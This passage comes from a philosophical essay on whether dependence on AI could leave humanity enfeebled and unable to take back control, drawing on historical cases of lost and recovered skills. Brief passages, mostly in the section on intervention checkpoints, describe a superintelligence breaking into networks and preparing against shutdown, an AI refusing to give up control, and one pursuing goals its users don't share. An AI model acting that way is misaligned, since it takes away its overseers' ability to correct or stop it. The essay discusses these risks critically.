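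The same complaint applies to Russell's remark about a human race that has lost its purpose. But Lewis is writing about paid jobs, and people can lose their jobs and remain competent. A retired engineer, for example, may still chair the town council and repair her own boiler.

The philosopher John Danaher makes a much fuller case for welcoming automation in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). According to IEET's *Automation and Utopia is Now Available*, he thinks that people should hasten their own obsolescence at work, but that automating the rest of life threatens their well-being because it undermines achievement, distracts and manipulates them, and makes the world harder to understand. They could reduce the threat by merging with their technology in a "Cyborg Utopia" or through a "Virtual Utopia", which he prefers. The Dublin Review of Books describes the latter as a retreat into virtual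 worlds where people devote themselves to games. Vector's review, *Automation and Utopia*, reports that he expects it to secure human agency, pluralism and stability.

Danaher only partly supports the skeptic. He agrees that paid work is dispensable, but he counts the loss of achievement as a harm. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects the cyborg option partly because it would make people too dependent on technology.

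His games also separate being skilled from being able to keep a society running, which proponents tend to treat as the same thing. The players in a virtual utopia could be extremely skilled, since a game without any difficulty is dull, and they could spend their lives getting better. A perfectionist who values achievement might find little wrong with such lives. But the players could live this way without any of them knowing how to keep the servers running or the water clean. If we still think their society is in trouble, it can't be because they are idle.

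### Dependence on aids and helpers

Disability activists and scholars have long argued that depending on aids and on other people is an ordinary part of life. People who wear glasses depend on them, and nobody thinks they are diminished by it. The philosopher Eva Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone depends on others in childhood, and most people do again in illness or old age, so a theory that takes independence as the normal human condition describes only part of anyone's life. Kittay was not writing about AI, but her point counts against anyone who treats dependence as a defect in itself.

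Judith Heumann, a leader of the American independent living movement, described independence as control over how things get done, whether or not you do them by yourself. A paralysed man who hires his own assistants and tells them what he needs runs his own life, though he can't get dressed alone. If he moves to an institution that decides when he gets up, he loses something important, even if he receives as much help as before.

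Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, comes close to the opposite view. He argues that true care must empower people to care for each other, and "also to no longer need care". He discusses Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt", in which children live in a house that ties their shoes and brushes their teeth, and are horrified when their father plans to turn it off. Christian admits that hospice care can't aim at independence in the same way, though he thinks it keeps something of the same spirit. His concession also applies outside hospices, because many people will need a ventilator or a wheelchair for life, and their carers don't fail them by leaving them dependent on it.

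The disability argument defeats the enfeeblement claim if the claim is that needing machines is bad in itself. It is less reassuring about a society that can't control its machines. The paralysed man can instruct his assistants, tell whether they have done what he asked, and replace them if they haven't. A society that had forgotten how its power grid works could still give orders to the AI that runs it, but would struggle to check whether the AI had obeyed.

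### Two contented societies

In an imaginary country called Openland, people decided over several decades to let AI do almost everything. They live long, happy lives and spend them on music, children and football. They also kept what they would need to run things themselves again within a few years, including archives, trained volunteers and a law that lets them switch the AI off. In a second imaginary country, Lockland, people live the same way and are equally happy, but they can't go back, because none of them knows how the systems work and no one is left to teach them.

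It is hard to call Openland a catastrophe without appealing to perfectionism. Its people have lost nothing they want, and they can get back what they have lost if they change their minds.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, might still object. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests, compares the result to placing the whole human race under a legal guardian, and calls lost autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". His objection depends mostly on that last claim, which he states as an assumption. He supports it with the example of the "happy slave", noting that American slaveholders defended slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were content. Those people had not chosen slavery and couldn't leave, and Krook himself quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from it, as saying that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Openlanders,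 by contrast, chose their arrangement, can end it, and really are happy.

Robert Nozick gave a better-known reason to doubt that contentment is enough. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, and he expected most readers to refuse to plug in. If they would refuse, something matters to them besides how their lives feel. Nozick suggested that people want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them.

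It is unclear how far we can trust this reaction. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half wanted to stay. People may simply be reluctant to give up whatever life they know. If so, we should not put much weight on Locklanders' satisfaction with Lockland, or on our own alarm at it.

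Openland's music, children and bridges are all real, so it isn't an experience machine. It is closer to another of Nozick's devices, the "result machine", which would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. The most disturbing thing about all these machines, he thought, was that they live our lives for us. Many people share that reaction, and a government that respects their preferences can help them avoid such a life. But their reaction doesn't justify overruling a neighbour who would gladly hand over her tax return, then her cooking, and eventually her career.

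Lockland does seem worse than Openland. People make equally little effort in both, so effort can't explain the difference. Locklanders are more exposed if the AI fails, and their grandchildren may want a different life and be unable to have it. Locklanders are also at the mercy of whoever controls the AI, or of the AI itself. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies an old ideal called republican liberty to AI. Under this ideal, you are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over you, even if they never use it, as with a slave whose master is kind.

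The political scientists Lovett and Whitfield argue that this ideal commits people to only a weak perfectionist principle. So objecting to Lockland because its people live under arbitrary power requires a view about what is good for people, but a much less demanding one than the belief that hard work ennobles us.

John Stuart Mill opposed most interference with people's choices, but he made an exception for people who try to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up their freedom altogether. A follower of Mill could make the same objection to the choices that produced Lockland. The parallel is imperfect, since people are free to make many decisions they can't undo, such as having children. But the choices that produced Lockland bind everyone born there, while having a child mostly leaves other people's options intact.

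### Whether skill is useful on any view of the good life

Proponents can avoid the charge of moralising by arguing that skill helps people survive failures and correct machines, whatever they want from life. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that includes enfeeblement among its types of risk, argues, for example, that if AI leaves people and institutions worse at making decisions, they may mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Its modest remedy is for societies to agree on measures of abilities such as numeracy, literacy, attention span and working memory, and to track them to detect any decline.

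Many worries about AI dependence mix this practical reason with a perfectionist one. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher examines the writer Nicholas Carr's reply to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Whitehead had compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which armies should save for decisive moments. By that reasoning, AI assistants are helpful because they spare us trivial thinking. Carr argued that unused faculties wither, so people who rely on machines will have less capacity for important thoughts too. In Danaher's account of the argument, this matters because deep thinking is valuable in itself and because it helps people solve their problems. A skeptic who complains of moralising has answered only the first reason.

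A rough calculation shows how much the practical argument can justify. Suppose AI systems fail disastrously in any given year with probability $q$, such a failure would cost $L$ if nobody could take over, and skilled people would prevent a share $r$ of that loss. Keeping them skilled is worthwhile if

$$qrL > c + e,$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of keeping them in practice and $e$ is the yearly cost of the mistakes they make when they overrule an AI that was right. If $q$ is one in a thousand, $L$ is twenty years of national income and $r$ is one half, the left side is 1 percent of national income a year. Few people's ideals would stop them paying that for insurance. But if AI became a hundred times more reliable, the figure would fall to 0.01 percent.

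So the argument weakens as AI improves, unless the possible losses grow as fast because people depend on AI for more. Meanwhile $e$ may rise. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner who overrules one usually makes its play worse. Krook expects whole societies to reach the point where people can make their own decisions only by accepting worse results.

The insurance also requires only enough specialists to keep things going. Openland has them, so everyone else there can remain idle, and a proponent who relies only on the practical argument has no objection to that.

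The risk that an AI has the wrong goals is harder for the skeptic to dismiss than the risk that it breaks down. An AI could very reliably pursue a goal that its users don't share. Whatever those users value, they need some way to detect the mismatch, and the AI's record of reliable service doesn't provide one.

### Whether we can trust Locklanders' contentment

A proponent can also agree that people's wishes determine what is good for them, but question whether Locklanders' contentment reflects their wishes. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that someone forms in response to the options available. Perhaps the only reason Locklanders don't want to run their own affairs is that they can't.

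But adaptation is often healthy. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54 percent of the people with moderate to serious disabilities in their study rated their quality of life as good or excellent. An outsider who dismisses these answers as sour grapes assumes the point in dispute, that a disabled life must be bad. A proponent who dismisses what Locklanders say about their lives risks making the same assumption about them.

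A skeptic can also turn Cholbi's suggestion against the proponents. People who had to work hard to eat may have learned to admire hard work, in which case admiration for self-reliance is as adaptive as contentment with dependence. Russell more or less supplies the evidence when he says people learned because everything would have fallen apart otherwise. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, rejects the focus on adaptation altogether. If he is right, proponents have to explain what is wrong with a preference for dependence without appealing to how people acquired it, which is likely to lead them back to perfectionism.

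It may be more useful to ask what people would want if they knew the facts and thought it over. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging someone's choices by her own values, including those of her ideal self, from judging them by a standard entirely outside her point of view. Telling a heavy drinker that he is wrecking his own plans applies his own values, while telling him that drunkenness is degrading, whatever he thinks of it, applies an outside standard.

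A proponent who wants to avoid the charge of moralising has to judge enfeeblement by people's own standards. Christian lists several reasons a carer might refuse what someone wants. The carer may have preferences of her own, expect the person to be grateful later, put the person's higher purposes ahead of passing wants, or have an objective idea of what is good for people. Appealing to later gratitude won't help with Lockland, because everyone there is already grateful for how things turned out.

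We could instead ask what their ancestors would have chosen. Many might have refused if told that the change would bind their grandchildren permanently. But others would have accepted, and it isn't clear why the dead should have the final say.

The appeal to autonomy therefore works better as a warning than as a judgement of people who already live in Lockland. People today can say whether they want to keep the ability to run their own affairs, so nobody has to guess what they would say on reflection. If they want to keep it but lose it through many small decisions, without ever being asked, they have not freely chosen the outcome.

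### Costs to other people

When an expert stops taking on novices, or a programmer stops posting answers in public, other people lose a chance to learn. Mill's harm principle allows governments to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. If dependence on AI harms others, a proponent can object to it without claiming to know what is good for the dependent person.

Mill described a similar problem in *Principles of Political Economy*. Suppose all the workers in a trade would be better off with a nine-hour day, but each gains by working ten hours as long as the others stop at nine. A law limiting hours would give the workers what they already want. Similarly, everyone might want a society that can look after itself but see no point in keeping up their own skills when nobody else does.

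Restricting AI to prevent enfeeblement avoids paternalism only if the harms fall on people who have not accepted them. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin distinguishes pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, which also restricts others. Forbidding companies to make cigarettes is impure paternalism if the reason is to protect smokers who know the risk. Similarly, a ban on selling AI that writes people's letters could be paternalistic even though it restricts only the companies.

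The skeptic can reply that nearly every choice affects others in this way. Someone who doesn't learn Latin makes it slightly harder for everyone else to find a Latin teacher, but no one thinks she has harmed them, because she didn't owe it to them to learn it. The collective argument also works only if people want what they are losing. If almost everyone prefers dependence, their individual choices don't frustrate a shared wish.

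The argument is much stronger for skills that everyone relies on, such as repairing the water supply. But the harm to others is then mostly the risk that nobody can step in when machines fail, which the practical argument already covers. The obvious remedy is to pay some people to stay in practice, as Openland does, which leaves everyone else free to do without those skills.

### An eroded capacity to care

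Rousse openly relies on a view of the good life. He builds on Christian, who fears that AI might encourage passivity as a bad carer does, and on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. Rousse thinks the real danger is that people will stop caring much about anything. He treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, including being moved by something unexpected, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with other people. For example, a dating app that narrows the choice to a menu leaves less room to fall for someone you would never have picked.

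Rousse calls care "morally neutral" because drug cartels care about their business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does about its work. He means that people can care about bad things. His view is certainly not neutral in the liberal sense, since it treats a life in which nothing matters very much as a poor one, however pleasant it is. Stoics and Buddhists, who have recommended detachment for more than two thousand years, might disagree. (Rousse could answer that they seem to care about detachment a great deal.)

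Rousse's version has the advantage of not confusing dependence with decline, since someone who needs help with everything can still care passionately. Openlanders, with their children and their football, may be doing very well by this standard. So may Locklanders, because being unable to go back doesn't by itself stop anyone from caring. A society could therefore have either the erosion of care or the loss of control without the other. Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure whether AI weakens any of the skills he describes.

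### Whether "humanity's potential" is a neutral idea

Proponents who call enfeeblement existential have to show a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. "Potential" sounds more neutral than "flourishing". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of futures that remain open to it, and he suggests that one simple way to value that potential is by the best future in the set. In symbols,

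$$P_t = \max_{f \in F_t} V(f),$$

where $F_t$ is the set of futures open at time $t$ and $V(f)$ is how good a future $f$ would be. An existential catastrophe is then a drastic and permanent fall in $P_t$. But $V$ is a view about what makes a future good, so the moral judgement is still there. If $V$ measures only contentment, Lockland may have lost nothing. If $V$ gives a lot of weight to achievement or self-government, Lockland may have lost most of what mattered.

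Perhaps we could drop $V$ and just count the futures. AI researchers use a somewhat similar measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it. In the simplest case, where the result of every action is certain and the agent can reach $n$ different outcomes, its empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is part of recent work on giving AI the aim of preserving human empowerment.

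Counting reachable outcomes treats them all as equally important. An agent that can reach 1,024 outcomes has 10 bits of empowerment, and if it loses half of them it has 9. The drop is the same whether the lost outcomes were all those in which people govern themselves or all those in which the buses are green. We need some idea of what matters to call the first loss drastic and the second trivial.

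We also have to decide whether to count the AI's abilities along with people's own. With an obedient AI, Lockland might be able to reach many futures that we cannot, including settling other planets, though its people could do none of it alone. If we count what the AI can do for them, enfeeblement could accompany an enormous gain in potential. If the AI ignored their instructions, Locklanders would have lost almost everything. Their own skills are equally poor in both cases, so the result depends on whether they still direct the machines.

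Defining a drastic loss of potential requires some view of what is good, but that view can be quite undemanding. Extinction is a drastic loss on almost any such view. Losing the ability to change course is a serious loss on very many, because people with very different ideals all want to be able to correct mistakes. Losing the habit of effort is a drastic loss only for people who think effort is a large part of what makes life good.

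The claim that an enfeebled humanity would have lost its purpose therefore needs an openly perfectionist defence, like the one Rousse gives for care. The objection doesn't show that such a defence must fail. Perfectionism doesn't have to be hostile to freedom either. Hurka (2021) points out in *Perfectionism* that a perfectionist who counts autonomy among the objective goods has a reason to favour liberty. But proponents can't expect people who reject their ideal to fear enfeeblement as they fear a pandemic.

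The claim that humanity would no longer be in effective control survives the objection much better. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that an enfeebled humanity would not be flourishing, but they could drop that remark without weakening their case much. They do need the claim that people would be unable to take control back. As long as people can go back, as in Openland, someone who doesn't value effort for its own sake has little reason to call the situation a catastrophe.

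## Whether lost skills can be recovered, and what irreversible means

Lockland's people can't go back because nobody there knows how anything works. A skeptic can doubt that they would stay helpless for long. People once worked out how to purify water and run a power grid with nobody to teach them, and their descendants could presumably do it again if they had to. If so, premise 3, that people cannot undo the loss in time, looks doubtful.

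A loss of skills can be irreversible in two senses. In the strict sense, people could not undo it even if they tried. In the practical sense, they could undo it but won't, because recovery would take too much time or too many resources, or would be in nobody's interest. Proponents seem to mean the practical sense, but the skeptic's remark about water and power addresses only the strict one.

A loss of skill alone is rarely strictly irreversible. If a language died before anyone wrote it down, its words could not be recovered, but a society doesn't need that language to keep its water clean, and people can rediscover the facts about water. A society would be strictly unable to run itself again only if something stopped people from trying, such as extinction or an AI that refused to give up control, and the missing skill would then be only part of the problem.

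Whether the loss of a skill is irreversible in practice depends on who would have to relearn it, from what sources, how fast, and for what reason. The radiologist in the hospital example could relearn from memory and old scans, and would if her job required it. If her whole generation were no longer around, new trainees could learn from textbooks, archived scans with confirmed diagnoses, and perhaps the AI itself. But someone would still have to pay them to learn a job that a machine was already doing.

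### Reasons to expect recovery

People usually relearn a skill faster than they learned it the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables, waiting, and memorising them again. If the first attempt took time $T_1$ and the second $T_2$, the saving is

$$\frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1}.$$

After a month he still saved about a fifth of the original time when relearning. Meaningful material lasts better. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested more than 700 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier, and found that they forgot a good deal in the first few years and then hardly any more for decades.

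Skills fade without practice. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of trained skills and found that after more than a year without use, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, with larger losses in mental tasks than in physical ones. But someone who has lost that much can still have a long head start over a beginner.

This is good evidence that deskilling can be reversed while the people who lost the skill are still alive. It doesn't apply to people who failed to acquire the skill, because someone who never learned has nothing to relearn. This weakens the skeptic's objection, since AI experiments provide much better evidence for failure to acquire skill than for deskilling.

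The skeptic's broader reply is that no one is born able to read a scan or repair a pump, so every society already teaches its skills from nothing each generation. Russell's estimate of about ten years of learning per person was meant to show how much effort it takes to maintain civilisation. But it also suggests that a generation that learned too little could be followed by one that learned enough, as long as there are still people able to teach it.

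Records can partly replace teachers. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which closed decades ago, made the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons, and its staff documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its scientists still use those documents to make decisions.

A few surviving experts can also pass a skill on to many people. Suppose 100 remain, each trains four novices every five years, and those novices then teach at the same rate. Ignoring retirements, there would be 62,500 experts after twenty years, more than the 50,000 needed in the imaginary country discussed earlier. If a shortage becomes severe, employers will pay more for the skill, which gives people a reason to learn it. But the calculation fails if no experts are left, and Ide's model suggests that the last few may not be the best ones.

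### Many chances to stop

Enfeeblement is supposed to happen gradually, so a society should have many chances to notice it and change course. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct an argument of this kind, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking, so a skeptic would have to extend it to enfeeblement.

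According to the argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it needs, developed a fully automated economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down when it became dangerous. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the threat by choosing well. Steven Pinker's short version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

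Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists offer little protection, because such a system could acquire resources without help, break into military networks and prepare for attempts to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. They are pessimistic about both, because AI systems have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for in 2023.

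Much of this criticism doesn't carry over to enfeeblement. Software that reads scans won't resist if a hospital decides to train more radiologists. But recognizing the problem may be even harder, since nothing signals danger when a hospital appoints one trainee fewer than last year. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that shutting down an AI embedded in power grids and finance could disrupt a whole society. That would be true of an obedient AI as well. A fully automated economy, which the skeptic's argument treats as one checkpoint, would come about through millions of separate purchases, and it is hard to say at which of them anyone should have stopped.

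The argument also assumes too readily that people will take the opportunities they have to act. Having many opportunities helps much less if the same obstacle could block all of them. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints and a 10 percent chance that people act at each, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all of them is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that competition makes action impossible at every checkpoint, and otherwise an independent 20 percent chance of action at each. The average chance per checkpoint is still 10 percent, but the chance of missing them all is about 51 percent.

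The numbers are invented, and institutions do sometimes notice that they have lost a skill and try to get it back.

### The US Navy and the stars

Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. The US Navy largely stopped teaching its officers to do this when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. According to the Navy's own account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), its university officer-training programme dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy did so in 2006. AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* dates the Academy's decision to the late 1990s, and Laursen's *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (2015) dates it to 1998. The full course probably ended in the late 1990s and the remaining lessons in 2006.

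According to Ocean Navigator, the Navy restored the training in 2011 for officers who navigate surface warships. The Academy began teaching it again in the summer of 2015, on orders from the head of the Navy. Teachers there said that computers were great but there was no backup.

The recovery was quick but partial. The new Academy lessons took three hours of a longer navigation course, and a spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that the students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. Commissioned officers at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, got 26 hours, less than a working week, which covered sextant practice and plotting a position from the results. The Academy probably lacked teaching time rather than knowledge. The U.S. Naval Institute has observed that military teachers are under pressure to add new subjects every year, and that they drop older ones that look archaic.

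The Navy also had people to learn from. Boing Boing (2015), drawing on a Defense One report, says the Naval Academy asked for help from the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Naval Academy's own ocean racing crew had kept using sextants too. Most officers' training had omitted the skill for between five and seventeen years, depending on which dates one uses, but people elsewhere in the country and on the Academy's own campus still had it.

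The Navy brought back celestial navigation because it feared an enemy might disable its electronics, but it was slow to act on that fear. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* describes a surprise exercise in 1997 that exposed serious weaknesses in the American military's computer systems. The Academy cut back celestial navigation after that exercise and didn't restore any of it until 2015. A skeptic can argue that the institution eventually corrected itself, though a proponent can reply that it first ignored the warning for eighteen years.

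### Making Fogbank again

The best-documented case of a lost industrial skill involves a classified material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. American weapons plants made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of the material to refurbish them.

By then the agency no longer knew how to make it. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant used for tests. All this happened within about a decade, even though the work had not been automated.

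The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But it opened the new plant a year late, stopped work in the pilot plant for a time to pay for other projects, and shelved the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort to fix them in time failed. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

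GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. That was about 2 percent of what the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

One of the problems shows how much know-how written instructions can miss. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 Los Alamos article on how staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. They built a modern plant and followed the reconstructed steps, but the material came out too pure. The warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in, so they had to change the new process to leave it in too. It seems nobody had written down that the impurity mattered, probably because nobody had needed to know.

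People disagree about what caused the trouble. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO described terrible mismanagement, not a lack of technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that officials only had to give the work some priority, and notes that others had cited the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads. Both groups have a view about nuclear weapons to defend, but they are partly right, since the plant opened a year late and the programme was delayed by almost exactly as long. But better managers would still have had to discover the impurity.

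The skeptic can fairly count Fogbank as a successful recovery. In a 2009 statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said it had solved every problem and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Recovery was possible even with few records and hardly any of the original workers. It took about eight years, with money, a surviving pilot plant, and help from other laboratories and private companies.

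The same case also shows the risk of inferring future ability from past ability. GAO recounts that after an earlier warhead programme ran into trouble, the agency's own review warned against assuming that people can repeat something just because they have done it once, but the agency then made that assumption about Fogbank.

### Pilots and their autopilots

Airline pilots are closer to what proponents fear, because they still do the job every day while a machine does much of it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

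All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance display turned off. Even so, they had lost little of their manual skill and mostly controlled the aircraft well.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of what was going on. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, four of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one completed the exercise without such an error. None ever practised this sort of navigation at work.

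The researchers also gave the pilots false airspeed readings without the usual warnings. All 16 said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them triggered it at least four times. The pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have stopped following the flight while the computer flew.

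An older experiment found a similar split between manual and cognitive skills. Casner and colleagues describe how Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills, but skills such as remembering procedures and picturing the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

Casner's study can't show a decline on its own, because it tested each pilot once and nobody knows how the same people would have done before they got used to automation. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments also did no better than the others in the failures, so the usual kind of practice may not be enough. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, goes further than the evidence when its safety material cites the study as showing that cognitive skills erode "quickly" without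 practice. If these skills do erode first, though, people may lose the ability to diagnose a fault well before they lose the ability to steer. They would still seem able to fly, but would lack the skill they need when the machine goes wrong. This is close to Grey and Segerie's worry about people who no longer notice bad advice.

Regulators noticed the problem early but responded slowly. An FAA team reported in 1996 that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of their situation. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), published a year before Casner's paper, responded to an increase in manual handling errors and advised that pilots should fly by hand more often. The European regulator, EASA (2013), found that airlines' policies ranged from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

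In 2017 the FAA again urged airlines to create more opportunities for manual flying (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). Its alert warned against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported the number. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that every pilot should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, and asks airlines to identify suitable times to practice during ordinary flights.

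That guidance came 26 years after the first report and is not binding, although separate rules require pilots to train in these subjects. The FAA also designed a survey, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to find out what 324 airlines and other operators had done about the 2017 alert, which suggests that it didn't know. Aviation therefore shows that an institution can notice a possible loss of skill, but it offers little evidence that the skill was recovered. It is also among the most closely watched industries in the world, and few hospitals or ministries have anything like a flight simulator to test what their staff can still do.

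### Did the Tasmanians lose their technology?

In all these cases other people still had relevant skills. Writers on cultural evolution often cite Tasmania as an example of a whole society that lost techniques with no outsiders to help. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, and its people had no contact with the mainland until Europeans arrived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in "Demography and Cultural Evolution" (2004) that during this isolation they lost technologies including bone tools, fishing gear and fitted cold-weather clothing, because there were too few of them to maintain difficult skills.

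In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most people fall short, but occasionally someone does better by luck or insight. With $N$ learners, the average skill changes each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how far a typical copy falls short and $\beta$ how much copies vary. In a large population someone usually surpasses the model, and skill improves. Below a critical size it declines, even though everyone is trying to learn from the best. For a hard skill with $\alpha$ nine times as large as $\beta$, the critical size is about 4,500. Henrich took the Tasmanian population to be roughly 4,000.

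Archaeologists and anthropologists have disputed almost every part of this. Dwight Read (2006) argued that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend mainly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for theirs. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) found that models like Henrich's link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological evidence. Some of the supposed losses may have been choices. Tasmanians seem to have stopped eating fish several thousand years ago, for example, but seals and seabirds may simply have been better food in a cold climate. (Colonial writers also used the idea of Tasmanian backwardness to belittle the people whose land the British had taken, which is another reason for caution.)

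We can't tell whether the Tasmanians were unable to recover bone tools or didn't want to. Even if Henrich is right, their case is a poor match for a modern country with archives and contact with billions of other people. His model may still apply to narrow specialities, though that goes beyond what he wrote. The relevant population is the people who learn the skill, and for many industrial processes that is a few dozen. Very few people knew how to make Fogbank, for example, in a country of 280 million.

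### What the recoveries depended on

The proponents' best reply is that full enfeeblement would remove all the things that made recovery possible at the same time. The Navy had surviving teachers, and NNSA had a pilot plant and outside help. Aviation regulators knew there might be a problem because they collected data on errors and could test pilots in simulators. In full enfeeblement, proponents say, the potential teachers, outside helpers and regulators would all have been relying on AI for the same things.

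A skeptic can answer that this assumes the process runs to its end, and that societies would recover long before then. But they would have to want to recover, and competition may discourage it. A hospital that pays trainees to read scans slowly without AI bears the whole cost, while other hospitals can hire them once they are good. If it skips this training and a patient dies ten years later because no one in the region can take over from the software, it loses no more than its rivals. In two recent formal models, similar incentives lead to lasting losses, in one because shared knowledge declines and in the other because people choose not to relearn.

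Competition can also lead organizations to recover skills, as it did for the Navy. A navy's rivals want to disable its machines, so a fleet that can manage without them has an advantage. Armies, intelligence services and perhaps banks have a similar reason to keep human backups. A company whose rivals all use the same AI doesn't have this reason, because an outage would stop everyone at once. We should therefore expect societies to recover skills more readily where someone may attack the machines than where the machines might only break down.

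Lost skills are harder to recover when AI works well. Few people will spend years relearning something an AI does better, and they will often be right not to. In its 2013 alert, the FAA said that automation had improved safety, even as it warned against depending on it too much. A society with reliable AI will also go longer without testing whether anyone can do the AI's work.

### When the machines fail first

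Premise 3 doesn't require the loss to last for ever, only until it does its damage. Suppose an AI that runs a city's water supply fails. Let $D$ be the time people need to find out what is wrong, $R$ the time they then need to relearn the work, and $B$ the time that stocks and improvised supplies can keep people alive. Recovery comes too late if

$$D + R > B.$$

An invented timeline shows how this could happen.

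| Time after failure | Water supply | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Tanks and pipes still hold water | Staff can't tell whether the AI, the sensors or the pumps are at fault |
| Day 3 | Tanks run dry and lorries bring a little | The city looks for retired engineers |
| Week 2 | Many people drink dirty water and disease spreads | Retired engineers run one of six plants by hand |
| Month 6 | Half the city has clean water | The first new operators finish training |
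| Year 3 | Supply is normal | The city has recovered the skill |

Nobody could call the loss irreversible by the third year, but the recovery would have come too late for people who died in the first month. Recovering the ability to make Fogbank took far longer, but that loss did no comparable harm because nothing urgently needed had stopped working. The old warheads stayed in service, and the Navy could replace their ageing parts while it waited.

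The skeptic has two good answers to the timeline. First, the city's neighbours would send water and engineers, so a national disaster would require many systems to fail at once. Second, people wouldn't have to relearn the work if they could repair the AI or restore the previous day's version, which might take only hours.

An accident in July 2024 gives some support to each side. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world at once, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Organisations that depend on the same supplier can therefore fail at the same time. But technicians got most of the machines working again within days, often by deleting a single file on each one by hand. They could do this because there were many of them and the fault was easy to understand. Restoring an earlier version of an AI also wouldn't help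 if that version had the same wrong goal.

A society can make the inequality less dangerous without restoring skills across the whole population. It can hold larger stocks to increase $B$, keep a few crews in practice to reduce $R$, and run drills to measure $D$ and $R$. These measures are far cheaper than relearning everything after a failure, but a society has to take them while the AI still makes them seem unnecessary.

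### Which kind of irreversibility is plausible

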